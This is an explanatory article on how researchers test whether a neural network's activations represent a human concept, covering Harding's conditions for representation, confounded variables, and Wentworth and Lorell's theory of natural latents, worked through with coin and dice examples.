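# How to tell whether a neural network's activations represent a human concept

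## What has to be matched, and what counts as a match

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, often report that some pattern of activations represents something a person would recognise, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of a piece on a board. Such a report matches activations, which anyone with a copy of the network can read off exactly, to a concept, which is part of how people understand the world.

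Those pictures include much that nobody observes. Someone who sees a coin land heads 70 times in 100 will probably conclude that the coin is biased and use the bias to predict later flips, although they have seen only the flips. The flips are observables, written X1, X2 and so on. The bias is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain the observables. Ordinary nouns seem to work similarly. A person sees patches of brown and green and infers a single tree, which explains why the patches appear together. Here, a concept is a latent variable in a human's world model, usually one with a name.

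A mapping assigns values of a concept to activations, so that one activation stands for "noun" and another for "verb". Anyone can write down a mapping, whether or not it is faithful. A mapping is faithful if the activations carry the concept and the network uses them as that concept, including on inputs not used to find the mapping.

Much interpretability research tries to reduce a network, or a piece of one, to a simpler circuit that computes the same function. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the "conceptually easy" version of interpretability in his essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. Identifying human concepts requires the "conceptually harder" version, which maps structures inside the network to things outside it, especially things that people also represent. Suppose a researcher finds that part of an image classifier adds two numbers, subtracts a third and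 passes on the result if it is positive. That description may be right for every input without showing whether the result estimates how much foliage the picture contains.

Wentworth holds that most of the value for alignment lies in the harder version. The best support for this is that people care about things like friends and cool-looking trees, and did so long before anyone knew of the quantum fields that make them up. The inputs to human values are therefore latent variables in human world models. To act on those values, a system needs internal structures that correspond to those variables, and anyone who wants to check what the system is pursuing needs them too. This version is harder because nothing guarantees that a correspondence exists. A network and a person might agree about everything observable but use different latent variables, though Wentworth does not expect the difference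 to be total.

The ranking depends on the purpose, since an engineer who only wants to repair a faulty computation may need only the circuit. The two projects also overlap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes up the common philosophical view that an internal state gets its content partly from its causes and effects. On that view, a good circuit is evidence about meaning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs (behavioural faithfulness) from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's own (explanatory faithfulness). Only the second kind has steps to which one could attach a concept, and attaching one is still a further claim.

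### Same predictions, different internals

Wentworth's running example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same long series of numbers between one and six. Alice treats the numbers as rolls of a single die with an unknown bias, while Bob uses a large and opaque neural network. After enough data, they assign the same probabilities to the next number. Alice can point to the part of her model that represents the bias. It is an open question whether any part of Bob's network also represents it, and their matching predictions are not enough to tell.

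Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize the agreement in *Natural Latents*. Each agent i has a model Mⁱ, which gives a probability distribution P[X, Λⁱ | Mⁱ] over the observables X and that agent's own latent variables Λⁱ. Agents A and B agree on observables if P[X = x | Mᴬ] = P[X = x | Mᴮ] for every x. The latent variables don't appear in this equation, so it does little to constrain them.

In a smaller example, a box holds two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. One model of this has a latent variable for which coin was drawn. A second model has no such variable. In it, the first flip is fair, and the second repeats the first with probability 0.82. Both models give two heads a probability of 0.41, two tails 0.41, and each mixed result 0.09. No number of observed pairs could distinguish the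 two models, even though only the first contains anything like a coin's bias.

Wentworth and Lorell connect the difficulty with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who made it famous in 1960 with a story about translation. A linguist hears speakers of a wholly unknown language say "gavagai" when rabbits run past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but Quine argued that incompatible translation schemes could fit everything the speakers say or are disposed to say. An interpretability researcher has more to work with than the linguist because they can read every activation and overwrite any of them. Geiger and colleagues observe that neuroscientists can only imagine having such access to the brain. Yet even when researchers know the exact value of every activation, they can still doubt what the activations represent.

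Networks with the same behaviour but different internals occur in practice. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two small networks, both trained to learn the boundary of an ellipse. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.99, but the lines their hidden units drew through the plane differed plainly in position and slope. This is fairly weak evidence, because two networks can spread the same variable over their units in different ways. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) go further in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysing two-layer linear networks exactly and simulating nonlinear ones. They find that networks can have similar functions but different representations, and similar representations but different functions. Robustness to noise in a network's own parameters forces its representation to fit the task, but good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs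 do not.

Other evidence suggests that humans and networks converge on shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that infants learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already picked out most of the candidate meanings. Researchers have successfully grafted parts of one network into another, and today's networks seem to contain many structures that people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is the default, at least to a large extent, and they use their theory of natural latents to look for conditions that would guarantee it. Without such a guarantee, each proposed match needs its own evidence.

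### Measuring dependence

That evidence is largely statistical, and five ideas from probability and information theory recur in it. The box with two coins illustrates each one.

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X with probabilities p(x) is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. Before the first flip, the two coins are equally likely, so the entropy of "which coin" is 1 bit, the same as for a fair yes-or-no question. A flip of the heads-heavy coin has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because it usually lands heads.

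Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. After a single flip, an observer who guesses the coin from the result is right nine times in ten, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain. A conditional entropy of zero means that X determines Y, so Y is a function of X.

Mutual information is how much knowing X reduces the entropy of Y on average: I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). One flip carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin also carries 0.53 bits about the flip.

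Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. The two flips are dependent only when the coin is unknown. The probability of two heads is then 0.41, whereas independent flips would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the coin is known to be the heads-heavy one, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first flip doesn't help to predict the second.

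The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is D(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), the average loss in bits from forecasting with Q when the outcomes follow P. Someone who mistakes the heads-heavy coin for a fair one loses 0.53 bits per flip, and someone who makes the opposite mistake loses 0.74, so the order of P and Q matters. KL divergence can also measure how close variables are to independent. Treating the two flips from the box as independent loses 0.32 bits, and the loss falls to zero once the coin is known. Real variables rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell state theirs with a tolerance ε. They count variables as approximately independent when the KL divergence is below ε, and one variable as "approximately a function of" another when its conditional entropy given the other is below ε.

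### Harding's three conditions

High mutual information between an activation and a concept is easy to come by. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, and no one supposes that the tree has a concept of its age. The most widely used account of what more is needed comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes a system that performs some task, a property Z of its inputs, and the activation h(s) that the system computes for an input s. The activations represent Z if they meet three conditions:

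1. Information: the activations, taken over all the inputs of the task, carry information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to be wrong about Z for some input s.

Harding draws the conditions from ideas that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

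Information is the easiest condition to justify, because a state with no statistical tie to Z cannot help explain how a system responds to Z. The measure is I(Z; h), the mutual information between Z and the activations h. A probe, a small model trained to predict Z from activations, gives a lower bound on it. The condition applies to activations across many inputs, because a single activation is a constant and so has zero mutual information with anything. It means "noun" only as one of many activations and relative to some way of decoding them.

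Information alone doesn't determine which of many correlated things an activation is about. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cells' activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries of objects in the world, and small elements of texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cells would represent all three.

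The Use condition rules out some candidates by tying representation to explanation. People say that a network represents Z to explain why it does a task well, and information that doesn't affect the output can't explain it. Harding states this as a counterfactual, that if someone reduced the information h(s) carries about Z and left the rest of the activation alone, the output would get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a language model continuing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If its activations represent whether the subject is singular, removing that information should push both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was", with "were" at 1%, the intervention has affected the verb's tense but not its number.

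Misrepresentation links a model's representations to its failures, as Use links them to its successes. In one of Harding's toy examples, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that the model represents parts of speech, since otherwise it could not misrepresent one. To test it, the researcher can change the activation so that it encodes "noun", leave everything else as it was, and see whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable. Information alone cannot account for mistakes of this kind. Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things that are on the right, yet both people's visual systems carry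 the same amount of information about where things are.

A small example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of symbols, in which the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a network has a unit that switches on when the second pair matches, and the network combines this with the state of the first pair to get its answer. The unit also switches on for a diamond next to a square, which makes the network answer wrongly. We could label the unit with the concept "the symbols match" or with "the symbols match, or they are a diamond and a square". Suppose half of the test pairs match, and one in ten of the others is a diamond and a square. The unit then carries 0.76 bits of information about the first concept and 0.99 bits about the second, which it tracks without exception. The network uses the unit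 whichever label we choose, so Information and Use together favor the contrived concept.

This concept fails on Misrepresentation because no input will ever make the unit wrong about it. (A researcher could still force the unit to a wrong value by hand, and Geiger and colleagues do count forced errors when they first illustrate the condition.) Because the unit is never wrong about it, the concept also can't explain the network's wrong answers on diamonds and squares. The plain concept explains them as cases where the unit represents two different symbols as a match. But the plain concept fits the network slightly less well, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, so a preference for it has to rest on other grounds, such as its simplicity or its success in predicting what the network will do next.

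*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition. It replies to Harding that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so the possibility of error does not belong in a list of conditions for diagnosing representation. It also objects that tying the conditions to a particular task makes claims about what a network represents less general. The second objection has some merit, since people use their concept of a tree in many tasks. The first seems weaker when the aim is to match a human concept. People apply their concepts with a standard of correctness, and without one a researcher can always redefine the concept until it fits the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep a modified version of the condition, which requires that inserting the relevant information from one input's activation into another's predictably makes the model mistake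 the second input for one that has the property. Meeting this requirement shows that an experimenter can induce an error, but not that the model's own errors arise in this way.

### How a correlation falls short of a match

The most common source of error is a confounded variable, one that tends to occur together with the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose half the photographs show wolves, and snow appears in nine out of ten wolf photographs and one out of ten husky photographs. A unit that responds only to snow carries 0.53 bits about "wolf", the same amount as one flip carries about the coin. It also meets the Use condition, because the classifier relies on it. When it responds to a husky in snow, it even seems to be misrepresenting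 the husky as a wolf. Photographs that contain one without the other, such as wolves on grass, are needed to show that the unit responds to snow. Where two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

A network can also contain information it doesn't use. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe units in bird classifiers that become active when wings are in view. Removing such a unit has little or no effect on the predictions. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in models that met several criteria for having concepts but failed the causal ones. Sometimes later stages can't use the information without further processing. Baker and colleagues note that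 the signals leaving the retina determine which object a person is looking at, but making that explicit takes much more processing. A missing effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because, as Harding warns, backup mechanisms later in the network may compensate for the change.

An activation may instead carry a coarser or finer variable than the concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that encode only how often the die shows a one or a two, whereas Alice's bias variable gives the rate for every face. Mutual information alone can hide this mismatch. Suppose there are four equally likely dice, each weighted towards a different face from one to four, and the activation reveals only whether the favoured face is below three. The activation carries 1 bit of information about the die, but the die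 has 2 bits of entropy. The conditional entropies reveal the mismatch, since the activation has zero entropy given the die, while the die still has 1 bit given the activation. With a finer variable, the pattern is reversed. Activations that distinguish oaks from spruces determine whether there is a tree, but knowing there is a tree does not determine the activations, so a researcher who wants to write "tree" into the network has to choose which kind. An exact match requires both conditional entropies to be zero.

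Finally, a match may hold only on the data that produced it. This can happen because the mapping is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. A linear rule over an activation of 768 numbers can usually reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 700 inputs, even a random one. The network's variable may also be narrower than the concept. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell up from down and can say whether two shapes or two faces match. If the child can't say whether two arrows match, the earlier tests showed at most a concept of sameness among shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues worry that a method that searches a network for a variable using a narrow set of inputs may likewise find one that exists only on those inputs, and that more powerful search methods make this more likely.

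## Choosing a concept that the model and the human must share

If a concept and an activation match exactly, each determines the other, so both conditional entropies are zero. A researcher can estimate these entropies for any given pair, but people have many concepts and networks have many activations. When a search finds no match, the researcher can't tell whether the network lacks the concept or they looked in the wrong place. It would be better to start from a concept that the network is bound to contain. Wentworth and Lorell work out which concepts are guaranteed in this way and call them natural latents.

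### Two agents and two parts of the world

As before, Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables X but may use different latent variables. The theory adds two requirements. First, they must agree on a way to divide X into parts, X1 and X2, such as two regions of a picture or two stretches of time. Second, each agent's latent variable must explain all of the dependence between the parts, so that X1 and X2 are independent given its value. Alice and Bob can disagree about anything outside X. They can also have learned from different data, as a reply beneath *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out. This matters because a network may have been trained on far more text than any person has read.

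The box from the previous section holds one coin that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin and flips it 20 times. X1 is the first ten flips and X2 is the last ten. Alice's latent variable, Λᴬ, is the identity of the coin. Bob's latent variable, Λᴮ, is somewhere in a neural network. Before looking inside the network, Alice wants to be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, for every Λᴮ that Bob could use without breaking the two requirements.

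### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given Λ:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] P[X2 | Λ].

It mediates to within ε if the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that this equation would give is at most ε:

D(P[Λ, X1, X2] || P[Λ] P[X1 | Λ] P[X2 | Λ]) ≤ ε.

This divergence equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the average number of bits of information that the two parts still carry about each other once Λ is fixed. The coin's identity mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once the coin is known.

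A latent variable Λ is redundant over X1 and X2 if it can be worked out from either part alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, each of which shows the bicycle's colour. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) must both be at most ε. The coin comfortably meets this condition, because ten flips are nearly always enough to identify it and leave only 0.0027 bits of uncertainty on average.

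Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A record of all 20 flips mediates, since nothing remains to be predicted, and so does a record of the first ten. A constant is redundant, since anyone can work it out from either part. Mediation ensures that a latent variable includes all the information the two parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and *A visual guide to natural latents* describes it as capturing "all and only" the shared information.

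### Every mediator determines every redundant variable

The theory depends on the theorem that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Λ and Λ′ can come from different models, built by agents that have had no contact with each other.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates why this holds by comparing Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can pass between them only through the pipe, so Λ′, which is present in both X1 and X2, must have passed through it.

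The exact version has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent, because each depends on only one of them. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable that is independent of itself is constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

For the approximate version, Wentworth and Lorell manipulate diagrams of probability distributions. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reaches the same result with a few lines of algebra. Start by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that it would not:

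H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X1), since extra knowledge never raises entropy on average. As for the other term, X1 can be informative about Λ′ in two ways. It can be informative about X2, which is worth at most I(X1; X2 | Λ), or it can settle something about Λ′ that X2 leaves open, which is worth at most H(Λ′ | X2). Adding these together gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2).

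The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three are zero, the bound reduces to the exact theorem. If they are small, Λ determines Λ′ except for a small remainder. None of the three terms depends on how Λ and Λ′ are related, so Alice can calculate her part of the bound without knowing anything about Bob's latent variable.

### What follows for activations

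Suppose that Alice's latent variable is natural, so it is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that any other contains at least as much information. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If two latent variables are both natural over the same X1 and X2, each determines the other, so they differ at most in how their values are labeled.

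*Why Care About Natural Latents?* turns each of these results into a statement about activations. For example, Bob's network has learned to predict a long series of rolls of a biased die as well as Alice does. Alice's concept is the die's bias, X1 is the first 100 rolls, and X2 is the next 100.

If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the two runs, those activations must contain the bias, and they may contain other things too. In the box of coins example, suppose Bob's network predicts the last ten flips from the number of heads in the first ten. This count mediates, so by the theorem it leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the coin, which is twice the redundancy error. The actual uncertainty is half that. But the count also distinguishes eight heads from nine, and someone who knew the coin would still have 1.84 bits of uncertainty about the count.

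If the researcher instead finds activations that they can estimate from either run alone, any information in those activations must also be in the bias. The activations might hold only part of the bias, such as the rate of ones and twos, or nothing of interest.

If the activations meet both conditions, they and the bias are equivalent, up to the errors. The uncertainty about the concept given the activations is at most the mediation error of the activations plus the redundancy errors of the concept. The uncertainty about the activations given the concept is at most the mediation error of the concept plus the redundancy errors of the activations. The researcher can therefore establish the two-way match by testing the activations against X1 and X2, which the model and the human can both observe, without labelling any activation with the value of a human concept.

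The finding about mediation is the weakest of these in practice. A network that stored the first 100 rolls unprocessed would satisfy mediation, but its activations would contain the bias only in the sense that a page of results does. Redundancy makes the match informative because it rules out such a record, which nobody could reconstruct from the other run. Even a two-way match is only a match in information, so it bears on the first of Harding's conditions but leaves open whether the network uses the activations as a person would use the concept.

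*A visual guide to natural latents* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each sort the flowers in a field into two kinds. Alice's kinds are tulips, which are red and under a metre tall, and sunflowers, which are yellow and much taller. Bob's are "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour. He expects 51% of the flowers to be snarks, while Alice expects 50% to be tulips. Both people's models predict the field well. In both, height and colour are unrelated within each kind, and either one is enough to identify the kind. So snarks must be approximately the same kind as tulips, and Alice and Bob could find this out without comparing definitions.

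These results concern what a network must contain if its latent variables mediate. Wentworth and Lorell also give two intuitive arguments, not proofs, for expecting natural latents in particular. First, a system that must pass information through a narrow channel to predict some observables from others will tend to keep the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. Second, a system whose reasoning must survive the loss of any single input will tend to rely on variables it can recover from several inputs, and a natural latent is the largest of these. Today's networks can often carry much more than the minimum information, so the first argument probably applies better to some parts of a network than to others.

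### Why nothing weaker will do

Naturality is sufficient for Alice's guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell show that it is also necessary. In their translatability theorem, Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, and each has a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

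The "if" part is the result about smallest mediators. The "only if" part depends on two mediators that are always available to Bob, X1 and X2 themselves. X1 is a mediator because no uncertainty about X1 remains once it is known, so it is then independent of X2. Bob could therefore use X1 as his latent variable, and Alice's guarantee would have to cover this case, so Λᴬ must be a function of X1. By the same argument, Λᴬ must be a function of X2. Λᴬ therefore satisfies redundancy, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural. The argument also works with errors. If Alice can guarantee that at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ remain given any mediator, then at most ε bits remain given X1, and likewise given X2.

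A network that memorises is roughly using the data as a latent variable. The previous section's model of two flips, which has no variable for the coin, in effect uses the first flip this way. One flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so someone whose own model included the coin could not have expected to find it in that model. With ten flips in each part, they could, because a model that predicted the last ten flips directly from the first ten would still have the identity of the coin in its working, even if nobody had put it there.

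The theorem helps narrow down which concepts to look for. A network may still represent a concept that fails redundancy, but it could predict everything correctly without that concept, so the concept's absence would not be surprising. If a natural latent seems to be missing, either the search has failed or one of the theorem's assumptions is false. For instance, the network might make different predictions from the human, or its latent variables might not explain all of the dependence between X1 and X2.

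### A worked example with a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the theorem using a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are X1 and X2. The bias mediates between them exactly. The median is roughly redundant, because the two batches will agree on it unless the coin is close to fair.

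To find out how roughly, they calculate how uncertain someone who has seen only the second batch would be about the first batch's median. Each batch has 1,001 possible head counts, so a short program can add up all the combinations, which gives 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is 6%, and the uncertainty in that case is about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

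The mediation error is zero, so the general bound is twice the redundancy error, and the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that the bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits. This follows from the inequality above, because the first batch determines Carol's median exactly and only the second batch contributes an error. Calculated directly, the uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits. In this case, the general bound is about three times the actual uncertainty, and the lower bound is less than one and a half times it.

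The guarantee holds in only one direction in this example because the median is redundant but does not mediate. Even if Carol knows that heads came up more often, she can still use the first batch to judge whether to expect 550 heads in the second or 950. A researcher who found network activations that tracked the median could conclude that the bias determines those activations, but not that the network represented the bias.

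### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists if and only if there are functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. The first condition is redundancy, and the second is mediation.

For example, suppose a table gives the joint probabilities of flower heights (rows) and colours (columns). If the only non-zero entries form two separate blocks, one for short red flowers and one for tall yellow ones, either the height or the colour is enough to identify the block. If height and colour are also independent within each block, the block's label is a natural latent. Shuffling the rows and columns would hide the blocks but would not remove the latent variable.

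A small amount of noise destroys this structure. Once every combination of height and colour is possible, however rare, the blocks join up and no informative variable can be recovered exactly from both sides. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* works through the simplest case, in which X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it. If a fresh flip replaces the copy one time in a hundred, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the information that can be recovered with certainty from either side falls from 1 bit to zero.

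The post connects the two conditions with two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. The measure for redundancy, proposed by Peter Gács and János Körner in 1973, is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed from either side alone. The measure for mediation, proposed by Aaron Wyner in 1975, is the information content of the simplest variable that makes the two sides independent once it is known. Mutual information always lies between the two, and *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (de Andrade, 2025) proves a similar ordering for descriptions that allow some loss. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. For two single flips from the box, the Gács and Körner measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.32 bits, and Wyner's measure is 0.74 bits. The simplest variable that makes these flips independent is the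 identity of the coin. So a concept can be the best possible explanation of some data without being guaranteed to appear in another model of the same data.

#### Temperature and the bias of a die

Useful natural latents are therefore nearly always approximate. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but large compared with a molecule. Temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of it, and the estimates from different chunks nearly agree. It satisfies mediation because the chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles everything else, so once the temperature is fixed, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help predict the detailed state of another, provided the two are not too close together. If someone predicts the gas well using latent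 variables that explain how the chunks depend on each other, one of those variables must be equivalent to temperature or contain it.

The parts of a system being compared can be separated in time instead of space. Some systems change randomly from step to step but conserve one quantity over a long period while everything else about them gets mixed. That quantity can be determined from either the state at the beginning of the period or the state at the end, and the two states have little else in common, so the quantity is approximately natural between them.

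The bias of a die is a harder case, because a single roll gives very little information about it. Over 1,000 rolls, the bias mediates exactly. It is also redundant in a loose sense, since any 999 rolls would give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. But the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove grows with the number of observables, and it is poor for 1,000. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each block alone gives a good estimate of the bias, and the bound then includes only two redundancy errors. Grouping helps quickly in the box of coins, where the uncertainty about the coin is 0.47 bits after one flip, 0.26 after two, 0.14 after three and 0.0027 after ten. Using two blocks also makes mediation less demanding, because the rolls inside a block can depend on one another.

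Even with grouping, no finite number of rolls can determine every digit of the bias, because it is a real number. This is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adds "to reasonable precision" when it describes the bias as natural. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures what goes wrong without that qualification. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls of the same die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her about half a bit of information about the exact bias that she cannot get from her own run, however long the runs are.

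Alice should therefore look for a rounded bias in Bob's network. Rounding makes her concept easier to recover from one run, but it leaves some of the resemblance between runs unexplained, because two runs with the same rounded bias will still be more alike than chance would predict. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the best possible compromise for two jointly normal variables. When their correlation is close to 1, no latent variable can bring the mediation error and both redundancy errors below about 0.2 bits at once. An error of that size is tolerable for a concept that carries many bits. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips share nearly 4 bits. It would be a serious problem for a yes-or-no concept, but such concepts are also the most likely to have the block structure that keeps the errors small.

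Whether a concept is natural always depends on the choice of observables. *A visual guide to natural latents* notes that painting all the world's tulips blue would change the best way to sort flowers by height and colour. It contrasts the two kinds of flower with what was polite in Victorian society, a category that an outsider would struggle to learn from a few examples. Before looking for a concept, a researcher should therefore write down the observables, X1 and X2, over which it is supposed to be natural, and check that the human and the network make the same predictions about both.

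#### Latent variables with noise in them

Redundancy, as defined here, requires each observable to determine the latent variable almost completely. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, used a weaker condition: leaving out any one observable must not lose any information about the latent variable. With only two observables, each has to give as much information about it as both together, even if that leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that below a certain temperature your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and your skin are independent. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin gives you no more information about the temperature, but you still don't know what the temperature is. The temperature is therefore a natural latent in the weaker sense, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, but not in the stronger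 sense, which they call deterministic.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but they support weaker conclusions. Adding an independent coin flip to one produces another stochastic natural latent, so two of them need not determine each other. The March version also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables are independent given the observables.

Ideally, every stochastic natural latent would come with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. For the mirror, the obvious candidate is whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a proof that such a deterministic latent always exists when a stochastic one does, for two observables, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair.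 A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked in the proof language Lean. The new proof shows that if some latent variable is natural in the stochastic sense with a given total error, then some function of the observables is natural in the deterministic sense with a total error at most 1,771 times as large.

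Other contributors soon brought that constant down to 96. Even so, a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with a total error below 0.96 bits, which would be useless for a yes-or-no concept. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is about 2, which would lower the bound to 0.02 bits. A researcher who finds a stochastic natural latent has good reason to look for a deterministic one, but should measure its errors directly instead of relying on the theorem.

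### Carrying a goal from one world model to another

Earlier work on artificial agents also raised the need to map concepts between world models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) asked what should happen to an agent's goal when the goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world, or ontology, and the agent replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent whose model uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its new model is quantum mechanical, atoms may not appear in it as distinct objects, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

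De Blanc's proposal applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action, the hidden state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the resulting state. To translate a goal from an old model to a new one, de Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A computer search adjusts φ and a second function, which maps old states to new ones, to minimize a sum of KL divergences. This sum measures how far the functions are from meeting two conditions. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it directly, and the two models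 should predict nearly the same observations.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result of ten searches matched the two ends with their counterparts and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The agent's goal therefore carried over to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state. That is a fair description when the translation starts from the old model, whose inner cells come back correctly about 85% of the time. When it starts from the new model, the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has no corresponding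 cell.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and it requires the agent to keep the same senses and actions throughout. The search always returns the best mapping it can find between two complete models, even if that mapping is bad. The natural latent conditions instead identify individual variables that are sure to have a counterpart in the other model, without supplying a mapping for the rest. Temperature, which the agent trained in classical physics was supposed to control, is one of these variables. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about separate chunks of the gas, and its latent variables explain how the chunks depend on each other, then those variables determine the temperature. The agent could therefore keep its goal even if nothing in the new model corresponded to its atoms. Wentworth and Lorell likewise argue that a new scientific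 theory has to recover the successful concepts of the old one, as general relativity does with Newtonian gravity.

#### The pointers problem

Human values raise the same difficulty, with the human's world model replacing the old model and the AI's replacing the new one. What people value depends on latent variables in their world models. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth adds that people care about the actual values of those variables, not their estimates of them. For example, someone who wants a stranger to be happy doesn't get what they want by falsely believing that the stranger is happy. The problem is to specify what these variables point to in the world or in another agent's model of it.

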